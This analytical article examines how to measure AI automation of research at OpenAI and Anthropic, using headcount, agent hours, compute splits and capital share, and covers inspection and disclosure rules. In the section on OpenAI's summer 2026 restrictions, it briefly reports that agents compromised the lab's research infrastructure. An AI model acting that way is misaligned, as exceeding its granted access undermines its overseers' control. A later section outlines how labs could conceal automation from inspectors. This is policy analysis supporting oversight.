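OpenAI has asked its researchers about trade-offs, which gives evidence that is easier to collect. According to the Russian account, 101 members of the research organisation answered. The median respondent would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. Someone who is indifferent at 40 percent believes that 60 percent of the team with frontier agents would achieve as much as the full team without them. If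 effort is proportional to headcount, frontier agents then multiply the full team's effort by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If the elasticity of effort with respect to headcount is 0.5, the factor is (1/0.6)^0.5, or about 1.3, because losing 40 percent of the people reduces effort by less.

The two answers together also give a rough estimate of the elasticity. If losing 40 percent of the people is as bad as losing 30 percent of the computing power, effort responds about 0.7 times as strongly to headcount as to computing power (ln 0.7 / ln 0.6). If doubling both would double effort, the two elasticities add up to 1 and the headcount elasticity is about 0.41, which would mean that people still matter a good deal at OpenAI.

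That number deserves little weight because the respondents were answering a hypothetical question, they may value their colleagues for reasons other than output, and a team without frontier agents could presumably still use older ones. But a lab could easily ask the same questions every quarter. If researchers became willing to give up 60 percent of their team but still only 30 percent of their chips, that would be an early warning that headcount was becoming a worse measure of effort.

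### OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026

OpenAI restricted part of its research in July and August 2026 while its researchers stayed employed, which looks like a natural experiment. OpenAI describes the sequence in its September report. On 20 July, it shut down the container service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter limits. The computing used for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts, fell sharply while teams changed how they worked. For two weeks, the company paused this kind of training on the latest models it intended to deploy. On 7 August, it moved work on its new model, Astra, into higher-security environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

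In the week after 7 August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2 percent. Chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the loss, so total allocation fell by only about 2 percent. These percentages imply that Astra-class work's share of the chips fell from about a quarter before the new restriction to about a ninth afterwards.

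The figures show that researchers moved their computing to whatever they were still allowed to work on. An inspector checking a limit on AI research would have needed the computing allocated to each class of model, because neither headcount nor total computing would have revealed that work on the most capable model had fallen by more than half. Even then, a chip assigned to Astra wasn't necessarily advancing it, since most of the Astra computing between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements.

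However, the episode is a weak test of headcount. OpenAI limited which models people could train and under what conditions, but nothing in the report suggests that researchers had to work without coding agents. Median spending on agents at list prices rose from over $600 a day in mid-August to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October, and experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Monthly figures could miss a stoppage of a few days, but there was evidently no month in which most researchers went back to working by hand.

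OpenAI's documented human effort on safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77 percent between January and September, partly through new hires and partly because existing researchers moved over from other areas. The growth picked up after July. These moves could have served as another test of headcount, by showing whether the teams that lost people slowed down, but OpenAI hasn't published how many people each research area lost or what those areas achieved afterwards.

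Its capability index can't replace the missing data. The index rises 16.4 points a year, so two weeks of progress is worth about 0.6 points, far too little to detect in the scores of a few models. The missing data are finer measures of output, such as how many improvements passed their tests and entered the main training run each week, and how many days the restrictions delayed a model.

With such data, OpenAI could compare teams that lost agent time with similar teams that didn't. If a restriction cut one team's agent hours by 60 percent and the team's rate of successful improvements fell by 30 percent relative to an unaffected team, the elasticity of output to agent hours would be ln 0.7 / ln 0.4, or about 0.39. This estimate would be valid only if the teams' computing power stayed the same, which it didn't in July, when the container shutdown also interrupted experiments.

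### Four figures a lab could report

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, four of which relate directly to headcount: the number of researchers on each team, how researchers spend their time, how a lab divides its computing power, and the capital share of its research spending. They recommend using the metrics together because each has a weakness that others can partly offset.

Counting researchers by team would have shown OpenAI's shift towards safety work, which a company total can't show. Chan and colleagues suggest also tracking the spread of performance within each team, estimated from salaries, computing budgets, code commits or progress against set objectives. They concede that none of these measures captures the most important contributions well. A widening spread could mean that AI tools help some researchers far more than others, but such a trend is hard to establish, as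 OpenAI's spending figures show. OpenAI says its heaviest users are pulling further ahead. Its 90th percentile of spending rose from about 7.5 to 9.6 times the median between September and October, but it had been nearly 12 times the median in mid-August.

Headcount can also stay high until a lab automates the last human task, and Chan and colleagues warn that this final step could speed up progress dramatically while the other metrics barely changed. For example, a lab might report 95 percent automation for a year with little change in pace, then progress far faster the next year after reaching 100 percent. Most of the metrics also lag, because they measure automation that has already happened.

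This makes it important to track the remaining human task directly, and OpenAI has started to do so by asking researchers who came up with the central ideas behind its models. According to Infobae, researchers who worked on pretraining credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was his but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas. These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to assign credit for an idea that emerges from a conversation. But if credit kept shifting from people to AI over several successive models, that could reveal a change that would not show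 up in headcount until much later.

Chan and colleagues suggest recording how researchers spend their time with software that uses AI to classify what is on their screens. A shift from writing code and analysing results to instructing agents and reviewing their work would be strong evidence of automation, although a change in company priorities could also shift people's time without any automation. The software raises privacy problems and can't measure mental effort or thinking done away from the computer. The most useful result for correcting a headcount would be the number of human hours still spent on each kind of work, because the labs' current disclosures omit this.

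A breakdown of computing would separate training, experiments, evaluation, internal inference and service to customers. Internal inference is the computing power a company uses to run its models for its own staff and research. If it grows faster than service to customers, research is probably using more AI, whereas growth in both could just mean the company is expanding. Chan and colleagues note that labs may classify the same work differently, that more efficient models need less computing for the same task, and that customer demand affects the split.

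### Why capital share needs a second figure

Capital share is computing cost as a percentage of all research spending. A lab that spends $300 million on research staff and $700 million on computing has a capital share of 70 percent. The share should rise if agents take over people's work, but Chan and colleagues caution that bigger training runs, changes in chip prices and waste can also raise it.

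Suppose the $700 million consists of $400 million for training runs, $200 million for experiments and $100 million for internal inference. The lab then spends another $500 million in one of two ways:

| Spending in millions of dollars | Starting point | Larger training run | More agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Training runs | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| Experiments | 200 | 200 | 200 |
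| Internal inference | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| Capital share | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Internal inference per dollar of staff cost | $0.33 | $0.33 | $2.00 |

The capital share rises to 80 percent in both cases, but agents do more work only in the last column. A lab therefore has to report internal inference separately. Dividing internal inference by staff cost, as in the bottom row, gives a ratio that a larger training run doesn't affect.

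Prices can still distort this ratio. If the hourly cost of running an agent halves while the lab doubles its agent hours, spending on internal inference stays the same. Pay can distort both measures because frontier labs pay staff partly in stock. If a rising valuation doubled the staff costs in the last column to $600 million, the capital share would be 67 percent, lower than before the lab expanded its use of agents. A report should therefore give quantities, such as chip-hours and agent hours, alongside spending.

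### How a lab could distort the figures

How a lab would want to distort its figures depends on the rule. Under a cap on researchers, it would want to report few of them. If a high level of automation triggered restrictions, it would want to report many researchers and little agent work. Chan and colleagues think companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

Relabelling people is the easiest way to get under a headcount limit. A lab with 1,500 researchers and a limit of 1,000 could call 300 of them product engineers, employ another 100 through an agency and move 100 more to an affiliated company. OpenAI's broad definition of a researcher shows how much choice a lab has in whom to count, even without intent to deceive. An inspector could instead count everyone whose account can start jobs on the research cluster, whatever their title or employer. This would include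 some people who only maintain the cluster, but it would catch most contractors and staff at affiliates. It would fail if several people shared an account or had agents start jobs for them.

Agents are easier to move than people. A lab could run them on a rented cloud, or have an affiliate buy access to its models so that internal inference appears as sales. An inspector could look for undeclared use by comparing the uses a lab declares with its total capacity. If a lab's data centres supply a million chip-hours a day and it declares 500,000 for training, 200,000 for customers, 150,000 for experiments and 50,000 for internal inference, then 100,000 are unaccounted for, twice the amount declared for internal inference. To count rented chips, the inspector would need invoices or the cloud company's records. To find affiliates posing as customers, the inspector would need a list of the largest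 accounts and their owners.

Whether outsourcing changes the capital share depends on what the lab outsources. If the lab in the example replaced $100 million of salaries with $100 million of contractor fees, its capital share would stay at 70 percent, because Chan and colleagues count all research costs in the total. But if it stopped running its own agents and bought the same service from another company for $100 million, its computing costs would fall to $600 million and its capital share to 60 percent. The lab would then look less automated even though agents were doing the same work.

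A lab can also understate automation by adding human steps that don't matter. If every agent needs a person to click "approve", no task counts as fully autonomous, even if people click without checking the work. Chan and colleagues mention this problem for lists of what AI systems may do without permission, since human approval can be a formality. Recording the time between each request and its approval would help expose this, because a reviewer can't read a thousand changed lines in four seconds.

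### What an inspector can check without learning research secrets

Chan and colleagues rate how sensitive each of their fourteen metrics is, which lets a reader weigh what an inspector would learn from a metric against what a lab would have to reveal. Agent hours are not one of the fourteen, so they have no rating.

| Measure | Records to check | Sensitivity | What the check can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
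| Headcount by team | Payroll, list of people with access to the research cluster | Moderate to high | How much work each person represents |
| Capital share | Accounts and invoices | Moderate | Whether the computing ran agents or trained models |
| Distribution of computing | Job logs that label each use | High | Whether the labels are honest |
| Researchers' time use | Weekly totals from tracking software | Low to moderate | The quality of the work, or effort away from a screen |
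| Agent hours | Start and stop times of agent sessions | No rating | How useful the agents' work was |

Headcount gets a fairly high rating partly because Chan and colleagues include salaries and performance objectives in the measure. A plain count by team would reveal less, and outsiders can already estimate parts of it from public profiles. Capital share is easy to check because companies already keep the accounts for budgets and taxes. Using tax definitions of research could make the figures comparable across labs.

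Agent hours may offer the best balance, because an inspector needs only the times of sessions, not their content. But they must be defined exactly. Infobae describes OpenAI's 5.7 agent workdays per researcher as a figure for each calendar day, while other accounts compare it with a human workday. If Infobae is right, agents do about 8 workdays (5.7 × 7/5) for each day a researcher works in a five-day week, which is 40 percent more than 5.7.

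An inspector couldn't tell from any of these records how much useful research an agent hour contains. That requires looking at actual tasks and results, which labs want to protect. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best example so far of such an inspection. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk despite Anthropic's redactions. It could also disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't assume they would have reached the same conclusion.

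A treaty inspector could adopt the same arrangement, but other governments would have to trust the inspector's judgement. It would also depend on how much access the inspector had. Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. If Anthropic is right that the redacted evidence could help other developers move faster, the parties to an agreement meant to slow AI research would also have a reason to keep it confidential.

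### What laws and voluntary commitments require

Current rules seem to let labs withhold almost all of these figures. Chan and colleagues write that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires a large developer to describe how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". That covers research agents in principle, but a company could describe its approach without stating how many researchers it has or how many hours its agents work.

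The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring figures. Chan and colleagues mention that it requires some disclosure of computing for the systems it covers, at a time when many frontier labs have stopped publishing how much they use for pretraining. They are discussing training, though, and the computing used to train a model doesn't include what the lab later uses to run agents. New York's RAISE Act, which Chan and colleagues don't discuss, deals mainly with safety plans and reports of serious incidents, neither of which obviously calls for any of these figures.

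The labs' own safety policies set thresholds for automated research based on its effects, not on staff numbers. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement if it helps researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI polled researchers on nearly this question, and Infobae reports that 27 of 28 would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. If such an engineer does half as much useful research as a researcher, this result implies that effort per researcher is at least 1.5 times its 2024 level. However, the poll was small, and people may prefer an agent because it is always available and doesn't need meetings.

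In both of its 2026 reports, OpenAI argues that AI companies should be legally required to track and publicly report their progress towards recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI. Its own disclosures are a useful start, but the September report gives ratios, medians and percentage changes without the number of researchers, so readers can't use it to calculate total effort. A law that required companies to report only "indicators" could leave that gap in place.

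Chan and colleagues suggest that governments begin with confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. They consider computing distribution and capital share good candidates for this. Industry totals would protect each lab's secrets and show whether agents are raising effort per researcher overall. But they would hide differences between labs, so a government would need each lab's figures to tell whether headcount still ranks the labs correctly.

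### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

There is fairly good evidence that effort per researcher has risen at both companies, but the size of the increase is uncertain. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that OpenAI's increases in research activity don't by themselves establish faster scientific progress. For Anthropic, METR has at least provided an outside estimate of the pace of progress. The table marks a sign as "likely" if several kinds of evidence support it, "weak" if there is only a fragment of evidence, and "unknown" if the necessary data aren't public.

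| Sign or figure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per researcher has risen | Likely. Agent workdays per researcher grew from 0.5 in May to 5.7, and nearly all polled researchers prefer the latest model to a human assistant. | Likely. Models improve about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. |
| Size of that rise | Unknown. The trade-off survey suggests a factor of up to about 1.7 from frontier agents. | Unknown. Staff guesses run as high as 12. |
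| Divergence from labs of similar size and computing power | Unknown. No matched figures for staff and computing. | Unknown, for the same reason. |
| Output holds steady when people leave or move | Unknown. Researchers moved to safety work, but there are no output data for the areas they left. | Weak. Agents took over from one team of interface writers, which doesn't do research. |
| Output falls when agents stop and staff stay | Unknown. The summer restrictions limited training, and agent use kept growing. | Unknown. No published case. |
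| People still supply the most important contributions | Likely, with a first exception in pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. | Likely. METR concluded that AI can't yet make them on its own. |
| Number of researchers | Unknown. Only company totals are available. | Unknown. The technical share of staff gives an upper limit. |
| Internal inference as a share of research computing | Unknown. Spending per researcher is public at list prices only. | Unknown |
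| Capital share of research spending | Unknown | Unknown |
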